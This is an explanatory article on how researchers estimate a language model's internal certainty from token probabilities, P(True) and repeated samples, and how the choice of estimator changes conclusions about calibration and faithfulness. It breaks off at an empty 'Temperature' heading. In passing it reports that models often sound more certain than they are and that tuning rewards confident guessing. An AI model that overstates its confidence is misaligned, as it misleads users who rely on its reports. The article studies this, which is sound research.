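# Measuring a language model's internal certainty: why the choice of method changes the conclusion

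## What does it mean for a language model to be internally certain?

A language model's internal certainty is how strongly it favours one answer over the alternatives. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they infer it from the probabilities the model assigns to words, from its activations (the numbers its network computes on the way to an output), or from how often it repeats an answer when asked the same question again. They then compare the result with how sure the model's text sounds. Many have reported a mismatch, usually that models sound more certain than they are. The methods need not agree, so such a claim depends on which one the researcher used.

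### From tokens to answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

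Temperature is the number the software divides the logits by before applying softmax. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words have almost equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. The network and its logits are the same at every temperature, so a certainty score based on sampled answers depends partly on a setting the researcher chose.

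Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which yields a base model. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. A further stage, often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains it towards the responses people prefer. RLHF can make a model's probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy. OpenAI reported this result for GPT-4, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) replicated it by comparing the base and chat versions of the open model Llama-2-70B.

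Getting from token probabilities to certainty about an answer takes a further step, because a model spreads its probability over different strings that make the same claim, such as "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) groups answers that have the same meaning and defines two functions over the groups. The credence *c*(*x*, *y*) is the model's probability that *y* is the correct answer to question *x*. The generation probability *g*(*x*, *y*) is the chance that a sampled response to *x* falls in group *y*. Researchers can estimate *g* by sampling, but they cannot read *c* off the model's weights. To infer *c* from *g*, they have to assume that the two are equal. Matta and colleagues call this assumption "sampling faithfulness" and point out that much research on repeated sampling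 relies on it without stating it. They leave open whether a model has coherent credences at all, and use *c* as a standard against which to test a model's behaviour.

### Certainty, expression and correctness

Expressed certainty is how sure the text sounds, or the confidence figure it contains. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure it as decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on the response. Some papers call this assertiveness. The ratings can come from people or from a second model. Expressed certainty can vary within a response. For example, a model might state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then add that he was born, "I think", in 1961. Correctness is whether the answer is true. A model can strongly favour a false answer, and its text can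 also sound very hesitant when the answer is true.

Calibration is agreement between a certainty score and the share of answers that are correct. A score is calibrated if 70% of the answers that receive 0.7 are right, 90% of those that receive 0.9, and so on. Faithfulness is agreement between expressed and internal certainty, whether or not the answer is correct. Yona and colleagues define it, for a response with *n* claims, as

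faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |decisiveness − internal certainty|

so that a response loses marks both for hedging a claim the model strongly favours and for asserting flatly a claim it favours only weakly.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, call faithfulness "faithful calibration". Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, use "epistemic calibration" for both agreement with the model's internal confidence and agreement with its actual correctness, which are different things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, use "calibration" only for comparisons with correctness, which is clearer.

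A thought experiment from Yona, Aharoni and Geva shows how a model can be faithful but badly calibrated. In it, developers train a model on conspiracy forums. When asked about a theory popular on those forums, the model gives the same false answer in nearly every sample, without hedging. The response is faithful because its wording matches how strongly the model favours the answer, but a confidence score of 0.95 on answers that are mostly false is very poor calibration. To calibrate the text, the developers would have to make the model hedge a claim it strongly favours.

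The reverse case is a model that gets 60% of its answers right and attaches "I'm about 60% sure" to every one. Its expressed certainty is perfectly calibrated. But if its internal certainty varies from answer to answer, the hedge is unfaithful for almost every answer and doesn't help the reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a constant score like this to argue that calibration alone is a weak test. Matta and colleagues add that the perfect result depends on the set of questions as well as the score. On the questions the model gets wrong, the same constant is off by 0.6 every time.

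### Estimators and the missing ground truth

An estimator is a procedure that turns something measurable about a model into a certainty score. Logit-based estimators compute the score from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Sampling-based estimators run the same prompt repeatedly and measure how much the answers agree. Trained-probability estimators learn from examples to predict the probability that an answer is right. They may be a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input), an output added to the model, or a fine-tuned model. Training-data estimators use how common a fact or wording is in the model's training text.

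All of these measures are proxies. Gani and colleagues describe their internal score as "an estimator-dependent proxy", and Zhang and colleagues decline to treat token probabilities as the true uncertainty. Correctness can be checked against an answer key, and decisiveness against human ratings. Gani and colleagues compared their judging model with such ratings and found a correlation of 0.884 on short texts. Nothing comparable exists for internal certainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva validated their sampling-based score on 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.97 between the scores from their judging model and scores from labels they wrote themselves. But the labels concerned whether one answer contradicts another, so the result supports the way they count contradictions but does not show whether that count measures certainty.

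One could instead prefer whichever estimator best predicts correctness. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. It argues that a proxy may reflect a model's behaviour while carrying little information about whether the answer is right, and it proposes learning a mapping from the raw score to the probability of being right. This is sensible for a user who has to decide whether to trust an answer, but it changes what a study of faithfulness measures. For the model that learned from conspiracy forums, a good predictor of correctness would give a low score to a false claim that the model repeats in every sample. The firm wording would then look unfaithful, although it matches what the model favours.

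### Why a stated figure usually counts as expression

Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. The prompts in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ask for a decimal between 0 and 1, a whole number from 0 to 9, or one of the words "low", "medium" and "high". *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) classes verbalized confidence as a form of "introspective self-description". It may therefore not be a direct reading of internal certainty, even though it is nominally about the model's own chance of being right.

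Most researchers nevertheless class a stated confidence figure as expressed certainty, because the model generates it token by token as part of the text the user reads. Yona, Geva and Matias accordingly put "I am 90% sure" in the same category as "I might be mistaken". The figure also shifts for reasons that have little to do with the question. When Zhang and colleagues placed criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks before their prompts, all three raised the stated confidence and weakened its association with the token probabilities. There is also some evidence from inside the network. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) locates one direction in the activations that carries information about accuracy and another that carries verbalized confidence. The two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, but they should be much closer if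 the stated figure simply reported the accuracy signal.

Some studies use verbalized confidence as the internal measure, partly because token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models and partly because stated confidence has performed well in some tests. Tian and colleagues found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities in several closed models, with mixed results for Llama-2-70B-Chat. Later comparisons do not all agree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which token probabilities did better on less common questions and another in which agreement among samples did better than stated confidence. Good calibration is evidence that a figure predicts correctness, but it does not make the figure a measure of what the model favours.

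The choice affects how to interpret a result. Ghafouri and colleagues define internal certainty as the probability that a model assigns to an output. To measure it, however, they ask the model for an uncertainty score along with an explanation of its verdict on a political statement. They rescale the scores using Platt's method, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed outcomes on a validation set, and compare the result with the assertiveness of the explanation. Both measures come from text the model wrote, so a weak relation between them may be a disagreement between two forms of expression. Matta and colleagues also include stated confidence among their estimators, but they specify that it requires the model to have accurate introspection and report it in calibrated figures.

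The distinction between logit-based and stated confidence is slightly blurred. In P(True), the researcher asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and reads off the probability of the token "True". Matta and colleagues count this as logit-based, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* lists it among the ways a model can state its confidence.

### Measuring agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both scores put the answers in the same order. The mean absolute gap is the average distance between the two scores. A response's faithfulness score is one minus this gap.

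Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a score with correctness. The researcher sorts *N* answers into bins by their score, takes the distance between the mean score and the share correct in each bin, and averages these distances, giving each bin *b* a weight according to the number of answers *n_b* in it:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) · |share correct in *b* − mean score in *b*|

The usual citation is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which found that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as they classified more accurately. Some studies measure calibration error by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averaging them, and taking the square root.

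AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The model that is always "60% sure" has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a well-calibrated score had an AUROC of 0.71, and the base error rate was 25%. Withholding enough low-scoring answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers.

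Five invented answers show why correlation cannot stand in for agreement in level.

| Answer | Internal certainty | Expressed certainty | Gap | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.72 | no |
| B | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.56 | no |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | yes |
| D | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.24 | no |
| E | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | yes |

Each expressed score is 0.8 plus one fifth of the internal score, so the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1. Yet the expressed scores are 0.40 higher on average, and the text expresses 82% confidence in answer A even though A's internal score is low. AUROC doesn't reflect the difference either. It is 0.83 for both columns because they rank the answers in the same order. ECE does reflect the inflated scores. With five equal-width bins, all the expressed scores fall in the top bin, where they average 0.90 but only 40% of the answers are correct, giving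 an error of 0.50.

The mean gap can also miss a mismatch. If the text had sounded 60% sure of all five answers, the mean gap would have improved to 0.26, even though the wording would no longer distinguish A from E. A weak correlation and a large gap are therefore different kinds of mismatch, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Ghafouri and colleagues, who mainly examined whether certainty and assertiveness rise and fall together, acknowledge that a model could do well on that test and still be "excessively bombastic or timid" on average.

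Suppose a second estimator gives the same five answers internal scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The model and its text are unchanged, and the correlation is still 1, but the mean gap falls from 0.40 to about 0.01. The model now looks almost perfectly faithful, whereas under the first estimator it appeared far more certain in its text than it was internally. An answer key can't settle which estimator is right, because both rank the answers in the same order and there is no true internal certainty to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues leave testing their conclusions under other proxies to future work, and any other study that relies on one estimator also leaves open whether the mismatch would remain under a different one.

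## How is certainty read from token probabilities?

Anyone who can see the probabilities a model gives to its tokens can turn them into a certainty score at almost no extra cost. The simplest logit-based estimator multiplies them together. For a question *x* and an answer *y* of *L* tokens, the sequence probability is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Π *p*(*y_i* | *x*, *y*_1 … *y*_(*i*−1))

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. The product is the chance that the model, sampling at a temperature of 1, writes exactly this string. No factor exceeds 1, so the product tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. The length-normalised form compensates by taking the *L*-th root:

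*P*(*y* | *x*)^(1/*L*) = exp[(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*y_i* | *x*, *y*_1 … *y*_(*i*−1))]

One measure of certainty is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) call the response probability in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. Its reciprocal, perplexity, rises with uncertainty.

Unlike both of these scores, mean token entropy includes the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose. At each position the entropy is −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. The estimator averages the entropies over the *L* positions, so a higher value means less certainty.

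For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually list the options under letters and read the probability of each letter as the next token. They divide by the total so that the options add up to 1:

*s_k* = *p*(*k* | *x*) / Σ_*j* *p*(*j* | *x*)

The certainty score is the largest share of the probability held by any one option. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) summarises the shares as a normalised entropy, which ranges from 0 when one option has all the probability to 1 when all options are equally probable.

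P(True) requires a second prompt. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model the question again with its own answer and read the probability it gives to "(A) True" rather than "(B) False". P(True) therefore measures how readily the model endorses an answer, while the other estimators measure how readily it produces one.

### One distribution, several scores

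Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and gives a probability of 0.40 to "Canberra", 0.25 to "It is Canberra", 0.30 to "Sydney" and 0.05 to one other city. For simplicity, assume each city name is a single token and ignore the token that ends the answer. Only one answer starts with "It", so once the model has written that token, "is" and "Canberra" are certain to follow.

| Score | "Canberra" | "It is Canberra" | "Sydney" |
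|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Mean token entropy (natural logarithms) | 1.22 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| Share among the three city names | 0.53 | – | 0.40 |
| Total for the city | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The top string has a sequence probability of 0.40, but the strings that answer Canberra have a total probability of 0.65. If the model answers "Canberra" without hedging and a rater scores the text's certainty at 1.0, the mismatch is 0.60 when measured against the sequence probability and 0.35 against the total.

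Length normalisation raises the score of "It is Canberra" to 0.63, above that of the more frequent "Canberra", because two of its three tokens were certain. The closeness of 0.63 to 0.65 is a coincidence. Mean token entropy is three times as high for "Canberra" as for "It is Canberra", but the same for "Canberra" and "Sydney", because it depends on how the probability is spread and not on which token the model picked. P(True) is missing from the table because it cannot be calculated from this distribution, and the researcher would have to ask the model whether its answer is true.

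### Probability split among wordings

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) gave that name to the way different strings for the same thing divide a fixed amount of probability. One example is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it ranked "Canada" higher.

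Their correction divides the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:". This way, an option isn't penalised for being rare in general. They compared this score with raw and length-normalised probabilities on 16 test sets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. The corrected score was best or joint best on 62% to 87% of the test sets, depending on model size.

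They also tried to remove the competition by reversing the questions. The original question was which explanation is most probable after "The bar closed because". The reversed question was which explanation makes "the bar closed" most probable, so every option is scored on the same string. In the original direction, the log-probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and −20 for "it was 3:30AM", which mean nearly the same thing. After the reversal, both scored about −12. This is good evidence that wording affects the scores. The evidence that it lowers accuracy is weaker, because the reversal improved raw scoring for only four of the eight model sizes, and accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model fell from 85.2% to 83.6%.

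*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) states that the split cannot change the model's choice if the total probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the difference in probability between the top two options. With "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the options, the unlisted strings total 0.30 and the difference is 0.10, so the split could change the choice. If the string with probability 0.25 were "It is Sydney", the model would put 0.55 on Sydney, even though "Canberra" would still be the most probable string.

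A safe choice of answer doesn't guarantee an accurate certainty score. If "Canberra" had 0.60, "It is Canberra" 0.25 and "Sydney" 0.15, the condition for a safe choice would hold, but the sequence probability of "Canberra" would still understate the model's preference for that answer by 0.25. Holtzman and colleagues' correction can rank options, but it yields a ratio that can exceed 1, so it doesn't measure how certain the model is.

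The direct remedy is to use the generation probability, which is the total probability of all strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from repeated samples. Kadavath and colleagues avoid the problem by showing the model lettered options, since each letter is one token and has no paraphrases. However, the scores then describe a choice from a list, so a high share for one option may only mean that the others looked worse. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against choosing it.

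### Answer length

A ten-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a sequence probability of 0.60. A forty-token answer with the same token probabilities has a sequence probability of 0.13. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects comparisons between uncertainty methods. The study applied eight methods to four models on four question-answering datasets and marked the answers with seven automatic procedures. Several of the methods correlated with answer length, and so did some of the marking procedures. For example, the version of ROUGE-L that most studies use measures word overlap with a reference answer and tends to give long answers lower marks even when they are correct.

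The two biases reinforce each other because a long correct answer gets a low certainty score and is also marked wrong, which makes the estimator appear to have detected an error. Under such marking, counting the tokens in an answer did about as well as genuine estimators. Marks from a second language model agreed better with human judgements on 450 answers, and under those marks the token count came last. According to a proof by Santilli and colleagues, marking errors that are independent of the certainty score pull AUROC towards 0.5 but, under mild conditions, should leave the ranking of methods intact. The ranking can change when the errors correlate with the score.

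They did not test expressed certainty, but the same argument applies to it. A hedge such as "I think it may be" adds tokens, which lowers the sequence probability. Hedged answers would then have lower internal scores even if the hedges were unrelated to how the model ranks possible answers, and a study could report faithfulness that comes only from the extra tokens.

Length normalisation removes much of this effect, but it averages the tokens that carry the answer with tokens that are easy to predict. Suppose the model begins with "The capital of Australia is", where each token is nearly certain, and then assigns a probability of 0.65 to "Canberra" and 0.30 to "Sydney". Over six tokens, the normalised scores are 0.93 and 0.82. The clear preference for Canberra becomes a small difference between two high scores, and stating either city without hedging would seem to almost match the model's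 certainty.

Some researchers rescale the scores instead. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, take the negative logarithm of the sequence probability, cap it at the dataset's 98th percentile, and convert it to a certainty score from 0 to 1, with the lowest raw value becoming 1. An answer's score therefore depends on the other answers in the dataset. A raw value of 2 becomes 0.5 if the raw values run from 0 to 4, but 0.8 if they run from 0 to 10. On a set of yes/no questions, the rescaled score averaged 59%, while the model's stated confidence averaged 90%. Because the 59% is partly a product of the rescaling, the scores can be used to compare how strongly the model favours different answers, but not to measure how far its text overstates its certainty.

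In long outputs, the stretch of text a score covers also matters. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with a single correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices. Scores for whole lines, such as a row of the matrix, distinguished correct lines from incorrect ones to some extent, but scores for the smallest meaningful units, such as a single entry, often did not.

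### First tokens and written answers

Reading certainty from the probabilities of option letters assumes that the model is about to write a letter. A model trained for conversation may instead begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable option letter at the first token with the option the model chose in its written answer. They tested six instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models, running each question ten times with the options in different orders. On the opinion questions, they identified the written choice with a trained classifier that agreed with human labels 99% of the time.

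On those questions, the letter and the text disagreed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, they disagreed in 51% of cases for that model and 9% for Mixtral, the largest Mistral model tested. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when marked on its text and 34.9% when marked on its first-token choice. Refusals and the prompt each explained part of the disagreement. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

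In such cases the score describes an answer the reader never sees. A study might pair a probability of 0.9 for option C with a hesitant paragraph in favour of A and report that the model understates its certainty. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers were also more robust when the researchers altered the questions. The two methods were about equally robust only for the one tested model whose first token matched its text. These models are old, and mismatches were less common in larger models, so rates may well be lower in current ones. Researchers can still easily compare the first-token choice with the written one and set aside the answers where they differ.

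Token probabilities can also hide uncertainty when a model reasons before answering. Once its reasoning has concluded that the capital is Canberra, the word "Canberra" in the final answer has a probability close to 1, even if the choice was doubtful earlier. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for written reasoning first, would disrupt calibration because the model cannot predict at the outset which answer its reasoning will reach. Their experiments confirmed this, even for base models.

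### Probabilities after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning tends to push the probability of the chosen answer towards 1. Proskurina and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, normalised entropy fell and the calibration error of the probabilities rose. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, entropy fell from 0.430 to 0.131 and calibration error rose from 4.4% to 21.3%, while accuracy barely changed (71.8% to 71.7%).

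Part of the effect could come from the chat template, the formatting that marks which text belongs to the user and which to the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the template's effect from that of tuning by running six instruction-tuned models with and without their templates and comparing them with the base versions. On MMLU, tuning alone raised calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the template added 2.7. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also reports overconfidence on MMLU after tuning, whichever tuning dataset the developers used.

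Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models are better calibrated. If a base model were 70% certain on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering those probabilities would reduce its prediction error, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning instead rewards whole responses and, as Kadavath and colleagues put it, tends to collapse predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which favours confident guessing.

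Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of their RLHF model by dividing its logits by 2.5. With two options, this turns a split of 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.76 and 0.24. The order of the options stays the same, so the tuned model may have kept information about its relative certainty even though its overall level of certainty shifted. However, they chose 2.5 because it improved agreement with the answer key, and a score fitted that way estimates how often the model is right.

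The raw probabilities of a tuned model may still be a valid measure of its internal certainty. If the model picks the same option more often after tuning, say 95% of the time, it does favour that option more strongly, even if it is right no more often. The distortions also have opposite effects on the measured mismatch between stated and internal certainty. Split wordings and long answers lower the internal score and make flat assertions look overconfident, while tuning raises the score and makes the same assertions look faithful. Tuning can also change stated confidence much more than the internal measure. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school science questions, Proskurina and colleagues found that stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% after tuning, while normalised entropy fell only from 0.188 to 0.173.

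### What P(True) avoids and what it adds

P(True) depends less on an answer's wording and length. A model that judges "Canberra" true should also judge "It is Canberra" true, and the score comes from one token however long the answer is. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than the average answer, and that this advantage grew with model size. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved it, and on short-answer tasks, so did showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. A P(True) of 0.55 may therefore reflect the prompt more than any doubt about the answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues, who ask for a 0 or a 1 and read the probability of "1", also found that the values lie close together.

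P(True) also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in either the model's turn or the user's. P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average in the model's turn, and 31 points higher for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Many studies would count a difference that large as a mismatch, although only the placement of the answer changed. Tuning also affects P(True). For the same Gemma model, the calibration error of P(True) was 0.02 in the base version and 0.65 in the tuned version with the chat template.

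Even a one-word verdict can be spelled in several ways, such as "True" and "true". *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "true" and all that mean "false", and uses the difference as the score. But if the two most probable tokens give the same verdict, it sets the score to 1, which can inflate the result considerably. For example, with probabilities of 0.30 for "True", 0.25 for "true", 0.24 for "False" and 0.21 for "false", the totals differ by only 0.10, but the score is 1.

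### What access the methods need

Sequence probability and its length-normalised form need the probability of each token in the answer. Mean token entropy needs the full distribution at every position, so it can only be approximated for OpenAI's models, because the company's interface returns at most the 20 most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues' method needs probabilities for strings that the researcher, not the model, supplies. P(True) needs the probability of a single token in the reply to a second prompt. According to Taubenfeld and colleagues, this requires the model to read about 20 extra tokens and generate one. Researchers can get all of these probabilities from models with downloadable weights.

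Closed models give less access to token probabilities, and in some respects less than they once did. Holtzman and colleagues could score their own strings with GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface in 2021, and Wang and colleagues obtained verdict probabilities from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 for their fact-checking score. OpenAI now warns on its *Create chat completion* reference page that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. On the company's developer forum, a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Another developer, in the post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get token probabilities from those two models by switching reasoning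 off, but not when also requiring the output to follow a fixed data format. Google's interface has also refused requests for token probabilities, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to a user in *Get logprobs at output token level*.

Probabilities collected with reasoning switched off come from a different mode of the model than its reasoned answers do. A researcher who takes expressed certainty from one mode and internal certainty from the other adds another source of mismatch between the two. The alternative is to work with open models, often small ones, as Hobelsberger and colleagues did with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and to assume that the findings apply to other models.

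## How is certainty read from repeated samples?

Sampling-based estimators need only a model's text, so they work on closed models that don't provide token probabilities. They use more computing time, since ten samples require generating roughly ten times as much text as one answer.

### Answer agreement

Answer agreement is the share of samples that match the main answer:

agreement = (number of samples that match the main answer) / *M*

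where *M* is the number of samples. In the Canberra example, the model gave a probability of 0.40 to "Canberra", 0.25 to "It is Canberra", 0.30 to "Sydney" and 0.05 to another city. At a temperature of 1, about 65% of a very large number of samples would name Canberra. Agreement is therefore an estimate of the generation probability *g*, the total for all strings with the same meaning.

Suppose a rater scores the decisiveness of the model's wording at 0.70. That score is 0.30 above the sequence probability of "Canberra", so the text seems to overstate the model's certainty considerably. But it is only 0.05 above the grouped probability of 0.65.

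Researchers choose the main answer in different ways. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority answer among the samples, while *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the greedy answer. These answers can differ when the most probable string gives one answer and several less probable strings together give another. A study of faithfulness has to score the answer whose wording it rated, even if most samples contradict that answer.

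### Entropy over strings and over meanings

Agreement ignores how the other answers are spread. Predictive entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

PE(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) ln *p*(*y* | *x*)

The sum runs over every string *y* the model could write. For the four strings in the Canberra example, the entropy is 1.22 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. But this treats "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" as separate answers even though they mean the same thing.

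Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to remove this effect. It takes four steps:

1. Draw *M* answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Add up the probabilities of the strings in each group *c* to get *p*(*c* | *x*).
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, SE(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) ln *p*(*c* | *x*).

In the Canberra example, grouping the answers gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05 and lowers the entropy from 1.22 to 0.79. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Grouping the two Paris answers lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

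Grouping also helps to predict errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested 30 combinations of tasks and models and found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. This is good evidence that differences in meaning predict errors better than differences in wording do, but it does not show that 0.79 nats is the right amount of uncertainty for the Canberra question.

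Entropy is harder to compare with decisiveness than agreement is. Each question gets a single entropy score, so the responses "Sydney" and "Canberra" would both get 0.79. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty scores, which depend only on the input, from confidence scores for a specific answer. Entropy also has no fixed maximum, so researchers have to rescale it. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) includes a version scaled from 0 to 1 according to the number of groups. With three groups, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10. Dividing 0.79 by 1.10 gives an uncertainty of 0.72, and therefore a certainty of 0.28. The wording with a decisiveness of 0.70 would then overstate the model's certainty by 0.42, although the gap from agreement was only 0.05.

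### Counting answers or adding probabilities

The procedure above needs token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues also define a discrete version, which uses each group's share of the samples instead. They used it for GPT-4, whose interface did not provide token probabilities at the time.

Suppose ten samples contain "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. The discrete version gives the two groups probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for an entropy of 0.61. The version with probabilities adds the probabilities of the distinct strings in each group to get 0.65 and 0.30, then rescales these to 0.68 and 0.32 so that they total 1, for an entropy of 0.62. Both estimates are below the true 0.79 because the fourth answer, another city, never appeared. The original probabilities added up to only 0.95, which indicated a missing answer, but rescaling removed this evidence.

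Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that rescaling can hide a difference in uncertainty between two models. In their example, two hypothetical models are asked whose coronation William Walton's *Crown Imperial* march was written for, and both produce the same five strings. The strings have a total probability of 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in the other, in the same proportions. After rescaling, the two semantic entropies are identical, even though the second model gives 60% of its probability to answers that never appeared. An alternative measure that keeps the unseen probability gives 1.83 for the first model and 2.20 for the second.

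Researchers need to rescale length-normalised probabilities because these can add up to more than 1. In the Canberra example, the values for the two correct strings are 0.40 and 0.63, which total 1.03.

The name "semantic entropy" also refers to more than one formula. Kuhn and colleagues estimated it with the plain average of −ln *p*(*c* | *x*) over the groups they found, which gives a rare answer as much weight as a common one. For the Canberra question, this comes to 1.54 when all three groups are in the sample. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability and gives 0.79.

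The choice between counts and probabilities matters less in practice. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions predicted errors about equally well. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the two versions gave similar values on average, though a very rare answer in the sample affected the probability version less.

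### Temperature

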